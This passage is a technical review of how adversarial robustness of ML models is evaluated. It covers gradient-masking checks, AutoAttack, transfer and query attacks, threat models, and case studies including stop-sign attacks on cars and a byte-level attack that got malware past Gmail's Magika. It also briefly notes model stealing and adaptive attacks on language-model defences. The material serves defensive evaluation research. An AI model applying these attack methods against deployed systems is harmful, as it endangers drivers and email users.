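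Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested many CIFAR-10 models for signs of gradient masking. One network, trained on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255, kept 77.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, although a larger budget should make the attack more successful. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%. Another defence, Adversarial Interpolation, still classified 4% of images correctly under PGD with no budget limit, which should have reduced accuracy to 0%. The stop-sign detector that Chen and colleagues attacked also showed a sign of masking, because single-step FGSM did more damage to it than the iterative Auto-PGD.

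Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking. For random sampling, they suggest 100,000 points or more. In the ten-input version of the rounding model, 100,000 random points would have only about a 0.06% chance of including an error. PGD with no budget limit would reveal the masking immediately, because the gradient is zero and PGD would never move. The signs therefore work better when used together.

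Gomes considers the checklist crude because its answers are mostly yes or no, while masking is a matter of degree. He adds a sixth sign, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and under a stronger one. An FGSM-trained network had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. But an undefended ResNet-18 also had a large gap, at 43.0% and 0%. The gap shows that FGSM is a poor test of the model, which can happen without any defence.

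### Transferred examples that exposed masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of the second warning sign. Earlier researchers had trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. The resulting model resisted one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still broke it. Because multi-step examples rarely transferred between models, those researchers expected the model to resist black-box attackers too.

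Tramèr and colleagues tested this with one-step examples built on other networks. They also tested a second adversarially trained network and three ordinary ones, with 10,000 images and a budget of 16/256. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong:

| Target | Training | White-box attack | Examples transferred from the other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 35.1% to 43.8% |
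| Inception v4 | Ordinary | 60.2% | 30.9% to 39.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 30.8% to 38.0% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 26.6% | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 21.4% | 25.7% to 31.0% |

The white-box attack, which used the target's own gradient, was the strongest attack on all three ordinary networks. On the two adversarially trained networks, it did less damage than examples from any of the other networks.

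The training method explains this result. It lowers the loss on one-step examples, which a network can achieve either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the one-step attack produces weak examples. On the ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so they hadn't vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions.

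Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss curved sharply very close to each image. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient avoids this region, and they report that it made the one-step attack considerably stronger. Their defence, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples built on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients.

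The white-box attack in the table took only one step, so the comparison shows that a single gradient at the original image was misleading. It doesn't show that all white-box attacks would fail, and attacks with many steps had already succeeded against the adversarially trained Inception v3.

### Attacks that replaced weak evaluations

Uesato and colleagues ask of any evaluation whether it would detect adversarial examples if the model had them. They chose several defences for which they expected the answer to be no, and attacked them in other ways:

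| Defence | Budget | Original type of attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | Transferred FGSM examples | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 2/255 | Transferred PGD examples | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2/255 | Attack on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradient attack on the average loss | 1% |
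| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 2/255 | Transferred examples | 75% | PGD on the denoiser and classifier together | 0% |

PixelDefend runs a long optimisation that makes gradients vanish, and JPEG compression rounds its input, but SPSA exposed both defences because it uses only the model's scores. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with repaired gradients and reduced its accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% under SPSA. Because the two attacks work in different ways, a quirk of SPSA is unlikely to have caused the fall in accuracy.

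The guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans each image before classification, won a 2017 competition with strong results against more than 100 black-box attacks. Every step in it is differentiable, so PGD could attack the whole system without a workaround for the gradients. The white-box attack beat the transfer attack by 75 points. Evaluators find that order reassuring because it suggests that the gradients are not masked, but the model had no robustness at all. Even a correct finding that gradients are sound therefore doesn't show how robust a model is, which depends on how few images the strongest attack can break.

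On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed but SPSA succeeded for only 0.2% of all images tested. This is better evidence against gradient masking than most comparisons provide, because it counts individual images and because the same researchers had shown that SPSA could expose masking in other models. They still called the result far from conclusive.

### AutoAttack as a worst case over four attacks

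Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by always counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this into a standard test, AutoAttack. It combines

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss,
- Auto-PGD with a second loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn,
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine labels, and
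- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The first two attacks address common faults in ordinary PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each reduction, it restarts from the best image so far.

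The other fault is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over all i ≠ y,

where z_i is the logit for label i and p_i its probability. When the model is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient almost vanishes. Take the earlier logits of 6.1 for "stop sign", 4.0 for "speed limit" and 3.9 for "yield". Multiplying them all by 100 changes none of the model's answers. But the probability of "speed limit" falls to about 10⁻⁹¹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and the gradient disappears.

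Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. Their second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ y.

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the DLR is −2.1/2.2, or about −0.95, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a similar formula for each of its nine target labels.

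"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two models, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. The papers had appeared at leading conferences, and some of their evaluations were meant to follow published guidelines.

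The four attacks have different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may not stop the others. But three of them use gradients, and if a defence masks its gradients well enough, the only effective attack left is Square Attack, which is limited to a fixed number of queries. Auto-PGD also did worse than the best version of ordinary PGD on some models, mainly defences with masked gradients for which very large steps worked best. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for every new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, also uses AutoAttack as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard listed more than 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

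### Close agreement between two weak attacks

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) treats high accuracy on transferred examples as a sign that its model doesn't mask its gradients. The defence kept 88% to 92% accuracy on examples transferred from an ordinary network, and 82% to 84% on examples from an adversarially trained one. PixelDefend shows that this inference can fail, because it kept 75% accuracy on transferred examples but 10% under SPSA. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* also checked two of the other warning signs of masking, which is better than relying on transfer alone.

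Gomes's measurements include models for which PGD and SPSA agree and are both far too optimistic. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |

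For Feature Scatter, accuracy under PGD and SPSA differs by half a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack is 28 points lower than under either. SPSA lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, but the difference is too small to rely on. The SPSA figures are all whole percentages, which suggests that Gomes ran SPSA on about 100 images. With that few images, a figure near 67% has a standard error of almost 5 points.

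The third model, whose developers limited the size of the weight updates in training, shows a different problem. PGD beat SPSA by almost 30 points, so the model passes the comparison easily, but PGD still left it with 11.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack broke it completely. PGD also beat SPSA on the last model, which Gomes doesn't suspect of masking, so checking which attack is stronger doesn't distinguish the two models.

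*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that a model with high accuracy under white-box attacks but only fair accuracy under black-box ones probably has some real robustness and some masking. This matches Gomes's point that masking is a matter of degree. But accuracy under a black-box attack depends on the attack's strength as well as on the model. A stronger query attack might reduce that accuracy to zero, and the evaluator would then attribute all of the white-box accuracy to masking.

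### Random noise that passes the checklist

Since 2018, researchers have often used the five warning signs in reverse, claiming real robustness for a defence that shows none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, looked for a counterexample and found one in Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals,

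ṽ = v + α · η,

where v is the original value, η is normally distributed noise and α is a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. Its developers had reported that it shows none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked each with 10-step PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with gradients averaged over 25 samples of the noise, which is expectation over transformation (EOT). At a budget of 4/255, the results were:

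| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | Not needed |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in the internal signals, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Under ordinary PGD, noise in the weights seemed to add about 10 to 12 points of robustness. With averaged gradients, every noisy network did worse than the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, including six based on DeiT-S, a Transformer-based image model. The remaining robustness can be credited to adversarial training, because the network without noise was more robust.

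One gap in the experiment is that Popovic and colleagues didn't repeat all five tests on their own ImageNet networks, but cited the developers' report that the defence passes the checklist. The networks that passed were therefore different from the networks that failed.

Noise also undermines the second premise of the inference, because it affects query attacks. SPSA divides the difference between two scores by 2h, where h is the step. If each score carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the estimated slope has an error of about

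σ / (√2 · h).

With σ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the error in a single slope estimate is about 7, which makes the estimate almost useless if the true slope is 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 pairs of queries. A query attack with an ordinary budget would fail, and the evaluator would see white-box attacks beating black-box ones. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

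### Kernel machines and the strength of the black-box attack

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, relied on the comparison for models that aren't neural networks. A kernel machine scores a new image x by its similarity to each training image,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity and αᵢ is a learned weight. They report that such models are more robust than ordinary neural networks on several sets of small images. To check for masking, they compared PGD with SPSA. For most models SPSA was weaker, and they took this as confirmation that the gradients weren't masked. The exception was a Laplacian random feature classifier, a faster approximation of a kernel machine. The table gives some of the accuracies on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images:

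| Model | Dataset | Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian support vector machine | KMNIST | 8/255 | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | KMNIST | 40/255 | 11.4% | 69.2% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | Fashion-MNIST | 20/255 | 8.3% | 50.2% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

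For the random feature classifier, SPSA showed that PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by more than 54 points at a budget of 8/255. Yadav and colleagues attribute this gradient masking to the random waves that the classifier uses to approximate the kernel, a few of which have extremely high frequencies. The slope of sin(ωx) is ω · cos(ωx), so a wave with a frequency of 1,000 can be 1,000 times as steep as one with a frequency of 1, although neither can change the output by more than 2. The highest-frequency waves therefore dominate the gradient at a point. They affect SPSA much less because it compares points some distance apart.

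For the support vector machines, comparing SPSA with PGD shows very little about gradient masking. At 40/255, SPSA left 69.2% accuracy on a model whose robust accuracy was at most 11.4%. If masked gradients had caused PGD to leave 60%, SPSA would still have been the weaker attack, and the model would have passed the check. The best evidence that the gradients were useful is that PGD itself broke almost every image at this budget. This evidence is weaker at 8/255, where both attacks left more than 80% accuracy.

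Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, although they think this unlikely. They used only one attack from AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model's scores are large. An obvious next step would be to run Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, as well as Square Attack.

### How much a pass should count

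Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on a pass. Let M mean that the model masks its gradients. After the model passes a comparison,

odds of M after the pass = odds of M before · P(pass | M) / P(pass | not M).

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% probability of masking, and 95% of models without masking pass. The result then depends on how often models with masked gradients pass too:

| Masked models that pass | Probability of masking after a pass |
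|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 80% | 46% |

If 80% of masked models pass the test, a pass lowers the probability of masking only from 50% to 46%. If the starting probability is 78%, the share of the nine defences from 2018 that relied on obfuscated gradients, a pass would lower it to 75%. A failure is much more informative and would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

Passing several tests helps only if the tests can fail for different reasons. Five independent tests of this quality would lower the probability from 50% to 30%. But random noise can weaken both a query attack and an iterative attack, so a model that passes one test because of noise will probably pass others for the same reason.

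Nobody knows the pass rate for masked models, and it depends on the attack. An evaluator can estimate it roughly by attacking a model whose weakness is already known, such as the same network without the defence. Gomes's SPSA attack reduced the accuracy of two ordinary networks to 0% and a third to 12%, so it can work. But the network trained with gradient clipping kept 41% accuracy under the same attack and 0% under AutoAttack. A better control is a model with masking similar to what the evaluator suspects. For example, if the defence adds noise, the evaluator can add the same noise to an undefended network and see whether the query attack still breaks it.

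A pass is stronger evidence against gradient masking when the black-box attack has broken such a control, when doubling its queries barely changes the result, and when it breaks almost no images that the white-box attack missed. Low accuracy under the white-box attack also strengthens the evidence, because it leaves fewer images whose apparent robustness could be due to masking.

### A failed transfer and an unusual detector

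Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, use a failed transfer as evidence against gradient masking. They attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from artificial neurons that communicate in pulses, each firing when its internal signal passes a threshold. Like rounding, this step has no useful gradient, so developers train the network with a smooth substitute. The use of a substitute is a good reason to check for masking.

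Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced EMS-YOLO's mAP from 0.528 to 0.042, a drop of 92.0%. The detector still produced 71% as many detections as before, but nearly all of them were wrong. Auto-PGD with 100 steps removed 89.0% of the detections but lowered mAP by 89.4%, slightly less than PGD did. When a stronger optimiser has a weaker effect, it can be a sign of gradient masking. Kang and Baek reject that explanation partly because examples built on other detectors didn't have the same effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas a masked model should be more vulnerable to transferred examples than to white-box ones.

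The failed transfer is weak evidence against gradient masking. Kang and Baek's main claim is that EMS-YOLO computes differently from the other detectors and fails differently. If so, the other detectors are poor surrogates, and examples built on them would probably fail against EMS-YOLO whether or not it masks its gradients. Examples built on EMS-YOLO also didn't reproduce the effect on the other detectors, which suggests that the models have little in common. The measure of transfer is ambiguous too, because it subtracts the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of mAP lost. A value near zero fits both a harmless attack and one that removes almost every detection.

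The direct results are more persuasive. An attack that removes 92% of a detector's mAP clearly has useful gradients, at least at this budget. The attack minimized the sum of all detection confidences. Auto-PGD did this more effectively than PGD, as its removal of 89% of detections shows, but lowering confidence isn't the same as lowering mAP. The difference between the two final scores, 0.042 and 0.056, is also smaller than the 0.03 by which clean mAP varied between runs.

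Masking could matter more at a budget of 2/255, where PGD removed only 59% of the mAP. Query attacks and the complete AutoAttack would test for masking more directly than transfer does, but Kang and Baek leave both to future work.

### Wrong objectives in complete pipelines

In driving systems, the loss an attack maximises often doesn't match the outcome being measured. The second warning sign, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one, applies only if both attackers pursue the same goal, because only then should the white-box attacker do at least as well. Suppose an evaluator runs a white-box attack on a car's sign detector and a black-box attack on the whole car, and the black-box attack causes more stop-sign violations. This need not indicate gradient masking, because the white-box attacker maximised the detector's loss rather than the number of violations.

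For example, suppose pattern A hides a stop sign in 80 of 100 frames but leaves it visible in the 20 that determine whether the car brakes, while pattern B hides the sign only in those 20. A gradient attack that maximises missed detections would select A, and the car would stop. A query attack that measures only whether the car stops would select B. The two attacks would select different patterns even if the detector's gradients are accurate.

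The redesigned stop-sign attacks of Wang, Luo and colleagues caused far more violations than the original attacks, although both used gradients from the same detectors.

Uesato and colleagues give a similar example that doesn't involve a car. A separate network that flagged statistically unusual images caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples, while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. The researchers then added the detector's score to the loss, so that PGD searched for images that fooled the classifier and also seemed normal. The detector caught none of these. PGD had usable gradients both times, but the first attack's loss left out the detector.

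An evaluator can separate a bad objective from a bad search by measuring both results with the white-box attack's own loss. Let x_W be the input that the white-box attack found and x_B the one that the black-box attack found:

- If L(x_B) > L(x_W), the white-box search missed a better solution to its own problem. Masked gradients are one possible cause, along with a poor step size or too few steps.
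- If L(x_B) ≤ L(x_W) but only x_B makes the system fail, the search did at least as well by its own measure. The loss was a poor guide to the failure.

Both faults can occur together, since ordinary pipeline steps can also mask gradients. When they do, the evaluator should choose a loss closer to the system's behaviour before trying to repair the gradients.

### Choosing the next test

The same result can have several causes, so the useful response to a comparison is usually another test:

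| Result | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A query attack beats the white-box attack | Masked gradients, or a poor loss, step size or number of steps | Compare the white-box loss at both solutions, then repair the gradient or change the settings |
| A transfer attack beats the white-box attack | The same causes | Start PGD from the transferred examples |
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | A distorted loss surface, or steps that are too large | Use smaller steps and several random starts |
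| An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails | Zero or misleading gradients, or an error in the code | Fix the attack before using any of its results |
| The white-box attack beats every black-box attack | Sound gradients, or weak black-box attacks | Run the black-box attacks on a similar model with a known weakness |
| All attacks leave similar, high accuracy | Real robustness, or a weakness that the attacks share | Count the images that any attack breaks, then run AutoAttack and an attack designed for the defence |
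| Accuracy falls when the attacker averages gradients | Randomness that hides the useful direction | Increase the number of samples until accuracy stops falling |
| Examples fail to transfer in either direction | Very different models, or weak attacks | Query the target directly |
| A black-box attack on the whole system beats a white-box attack on a component | The wrong objective, or masking elsewhere in the pipeline | Measure both inputs with the component's loss and with the system's behaviour |

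Starting PGD from an example that only a black-box attack found can also show why PGD missed it. If PGD stays among misclassified images and raises the loss further, the gradients there are useful, and PGD only failed to reach that region from the original image. More random starts may help it do so. If PGD moves back to an image that the model classifies correctly, the gradients point in the wrong direction even next to a known error, and more random starts would probably fail too.

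## Which attacker a robustness claim should name

All of these tests measure robustness against an attacker the evaluator has chosen, and researchers disagree about who that should be. Some think evaluators should always assume an attacker who knows the whole system and designs the attack for it. Others think they should assume the attackers a product will probably face, who rarely have its weights. A third group counts only harm caused by the complete system.

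### The case for assuming the worst

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning in their 2019 guidance on evaluating defences, arguing that a defender can't count on keeping the defence's algorithm secret, even against a black-box attacker. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it with queries.

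Drawing new random numbers for each input meets both conditions, but adding a fixed number to the model's output doesn't. If the model would normally give "stop sign" a score of 0.90 and the system returns 0.93, an attacker who can work out the normal score learns that the secret number is 0.03.

The main advantage of a white-box evaluation is that it also covers weaker attackers. Carlini and colleagues want the attack to be adaptive as well, because researchers tuned the existing attacks on older defences. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

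Their guidance still allows evaluations against realistic attackers. They expect a test of a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to differ from a worst-case test of a car's vision system, and they ask that security claims describe a plausible adversary. They even doubt that many people have a financial reason to attack self-driving cars. But worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because a system that withstands a deliberate search for failures is also unlikely to fail by accident.

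### The attackers companies actually see

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They also studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing pages, websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and those in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

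This shows that simple tricks still work, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses gradients. The pages examined were ones the detector was unsure about, so they wouldn't have included a page that made it confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Their argument is mainly economic. Attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort, and counting queries leaves out the time they spend. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

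Other evidence suggests that research overestimates what attackers can do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that many published attacks need impractical numbers of queries. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial cloud services directly and found query-based attacks less effective than earlier papers had reported. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally can't query.

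Grosse and colleagues found that the assumptions behind all six types of attack they studied, including adversarial examples, hold for some real systems. Some attacks need few queries, so a query limit alone doesn't make a system safe.

### A defence against attackers who use public models

If most attackers have limited knowledge, a defence that stops only them can still be worthwhile. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is designed for an attacker who can craft attacks on any public model for the same task, but can't train a model or send the target many queries. It relies on the operator to keep the target's weights secret and to block query attacks by other means.

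They first used PGD to build adversarial examples on three or four public models, then trained a new model on these examples as well as on clean images. The public models had each been through a different kind of training, such as ordinary or adversarial training, because this mattered more than their architecture. To test the result, the researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gave 264 transfer attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the transfer column giving the most damaging of the 264:

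| Model | No attack | Transfer from public models | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

Whether PubDef or adversarial training is more robust depends on the attack. PubDef's accuracy is about 20 points higher against transfer attacks but almost 59 points lower against attacks that use 1,000 queries. White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%.

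Even the 88.6% may overstate robustness to the stated attacker, who can submit more than one input. It comes from using the same attack on every image, and an attacker who tried several attacks on each image would probably succeed on more of them.

Sitawarin and colleagues also combined PubDef with a defence against query attacks that adds random noise. Accuracy against Square Attack with 1,000 queries rose to 79.8%. But the same noise raised the accuracy of an otherwise undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%, so much of the improvement probably comes from noisy answers disrupting the attack. An attacker who could average repeated answers might undo some of that improvement.

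### The case for counting only harm from the whole system

A wrong box in one camera frame doesn't injure anyone by itself. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues point out that most research studies neural networks on their own, and argue for examining the security of the whole product. The low rate at which attacks transfer to commercial cars supports this view.

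Facebook's spam filter shows why a system can be harder to attack than its models. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has four layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale activity such as query attacks, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. The filter also delays its response, so attackers get little information about what gave them away.

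A system-level result depends on every part of the product, so an update to the tracker or the braking software can make it out of date even if the detector stays the same.

### How long a model stays secret

A robustness claim that assumes the attacker doesn't know the model's weights holds only while those weights stay secret. Gmail uses Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type, to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was using the same ones. Anyone could therefore mount a white-box attack on the model.

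The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change and altered only parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments. Changing at most 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file formats.

Replacing the published weights with secret ones gave only limited protection. When the attacker's surrogate differed from the target only in its random starting point and the order of its training data, attacks that changed 10 bytes still succeeded 35% of the time. Training more surrogates brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. Weights therefore make a poor cryptographic key, because attacks on the old model may still work on its replacement. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence that relies on a small set of secrets. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Gmail now uses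 this defence.

Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models for under $20, apart from differences that don't affect the output. This falls well short of white-box access, because one layer isn't enough to compute gradients through the whole model.

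A transfer attack needs only an imitation of the target model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, for under $300. In *Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), a comparison of published attacks, the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate within 7.3% of the best white-box attack's, but attackers without the training data or similar data did much worse.

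A car's model weights are harder to protect than a cloud service's because every customer has a copy. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can reverse-engineer a model once it is on users' devices. If the chance of a leak were 10% a year, the chance of at least one over 12 years on the road would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, and one leak exposes every car with the same software. Updates can shorten the time cars are exposed, but only if old attacks don't transfer to the new model.

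### Whether attackers adapt to a defence

Researchers who study a defence usually find better attacks on it. The best-known example is the work of Athalye and colleagues, who attacked nine defences from 2018. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. An attacker with the original code could have skipped most of the rebuilding.

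*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen more defences. The researchers read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses, usually wrote a loss that was easier to optimise, and revised the attack after each failure. They think some versions of the defensive techniques may still improve robustness.

Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defences which had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks failed against adaptive ones.

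These results show that skilled people can adapt, but not that criminals will find it worthwhile. Grosse and colleagues assume that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost. If an attack costs C to develop, succeeds with probability p and earns G each time, then using it N times is profitable when

N · p · G > C.

Suppose C is $20,000 and G is $50. The attacker needs more than 400 successes to make a profit, which takes about 445 attempts at a 90% success rate or 2,000 at 20%. For someone sending malware by email, 2,000 attempts may cost almost nothing. A lower success rate deters attackers more if each failure alerts the defender, as PubDef assumes. A sticker that fails to fool a passing car probably alerts nobody, so the attacker can leave it in place and wait for the next car.

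### Whether the claim concerns a model or a product

The Gmail study also attacked the whole product. Gmail used the file extension as well as Magika and sent anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, so fooling Magika wasn't enough. The researchers removed the extension, chose a malicious PDF that common antivirus software didn't recognise, and altered it to also fool older file-type checks. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. The recipient still had to open a file with no extension, which worked on Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

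This demonstration shows that an attack on the whole system was possible, but it gives no success rate. The 90% figure for Magika would overstate the danger to users, since the attack also had to get past the other checks. Testing only the malware scanners would understate the danger, because the attack sent the file to the wrong scanner.

Each layer of Facebook's filter gives the defender another chance to stop an attack, whereas Magika's output determines which scanner examines the file. A car's perception pipeline can work either way, since its later stages may correct an error or make it worse. A robustness claim about a model therefore can't replace one about the product, or vice versa.

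For a model inside a car, the best default is a white-box, adaptive attacker, because customers have the weights for years and failed attacks are hard to notice. A narrower claim can be reasonable for a cloud service that limits queries and can replace its secrets, as long as the claim states those conditions.

### Wording a claim so that others can check it

Carlini and colleagues want robustness claims to be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could contradict them. "Our stop-sign recognition is robust to black-box attacks" isn't falsifiable because it doesn't specify what would count as a counterexample. It also leaves "black-box" undefined. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose black-box attacker has no data for training a surrogate, and another whose black-box attacker already has trained models for the same task.

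A clearer version, with invented details, could read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Clearer version |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker knows the detector's architecture and how the defence works, but has neither the weights nor the car's hardware |
| Entry point | Printed stickers on the face of a real stop sign |
| Target | The complete car with software version 4.2, driving at 30 mph in dry daylight |
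| Perturbation budget | The stickers cover at most 10% of the sign |
| Query limit | No queries to the car before the attack |
| Success measure | The car crosses the stop line without stopping |
| Attacks tried | 30 patterns, optimised on five surrogate detectors with the defence included, and tested in 10 approaches each |

The claim is that no attack within the limits in the first five rows achieves the result in the sixth, so one that does would refute it. An attack with larger stickers wouldn't refute it, though it might reveal a serious danger.

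The last row shows how thoroughly the evaluator searched for a working attack. If the car stopped in all 300 approaches and the approaches were independent, the failure rate for such patterns would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But if each pattern works either every time or never, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials, and up to about 10% of such patterns could still work. Neither figure limits how often a better attack could succeed. The evaluator should also report how often the car fails to stop for clean signs, and check for signs of gradient masking when using the model's gradients.

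The clearer claim covers much less than the original seemed to. It excludes attackers who have bought the same car and tested its hardware, and attackers who can send it queries. It also excludes forged lidar points, light projected onto the sign, and false stop signs that make the car brake. It doesn't apply at night, in rain, at other speeds or after the next software update.

The manufacturer has the weights, so it can repeat the test with patterns optimised on the car's own detector. Publishing both results would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy is 88.6% under transfer attacks and 0% under white-box attacks, so its protection depends entirely on the attacker's limited access.

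Outsiders can't easily check a claim that depends on secret weights. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code and the exact model they tested, but publishing the model would remove the secrecy that the claim depends on. A manufacturer could instead give independent testers confidential access. Publishing Magika made the attack on Gmail easier, but it also let researchers find the weakness and help fix it.
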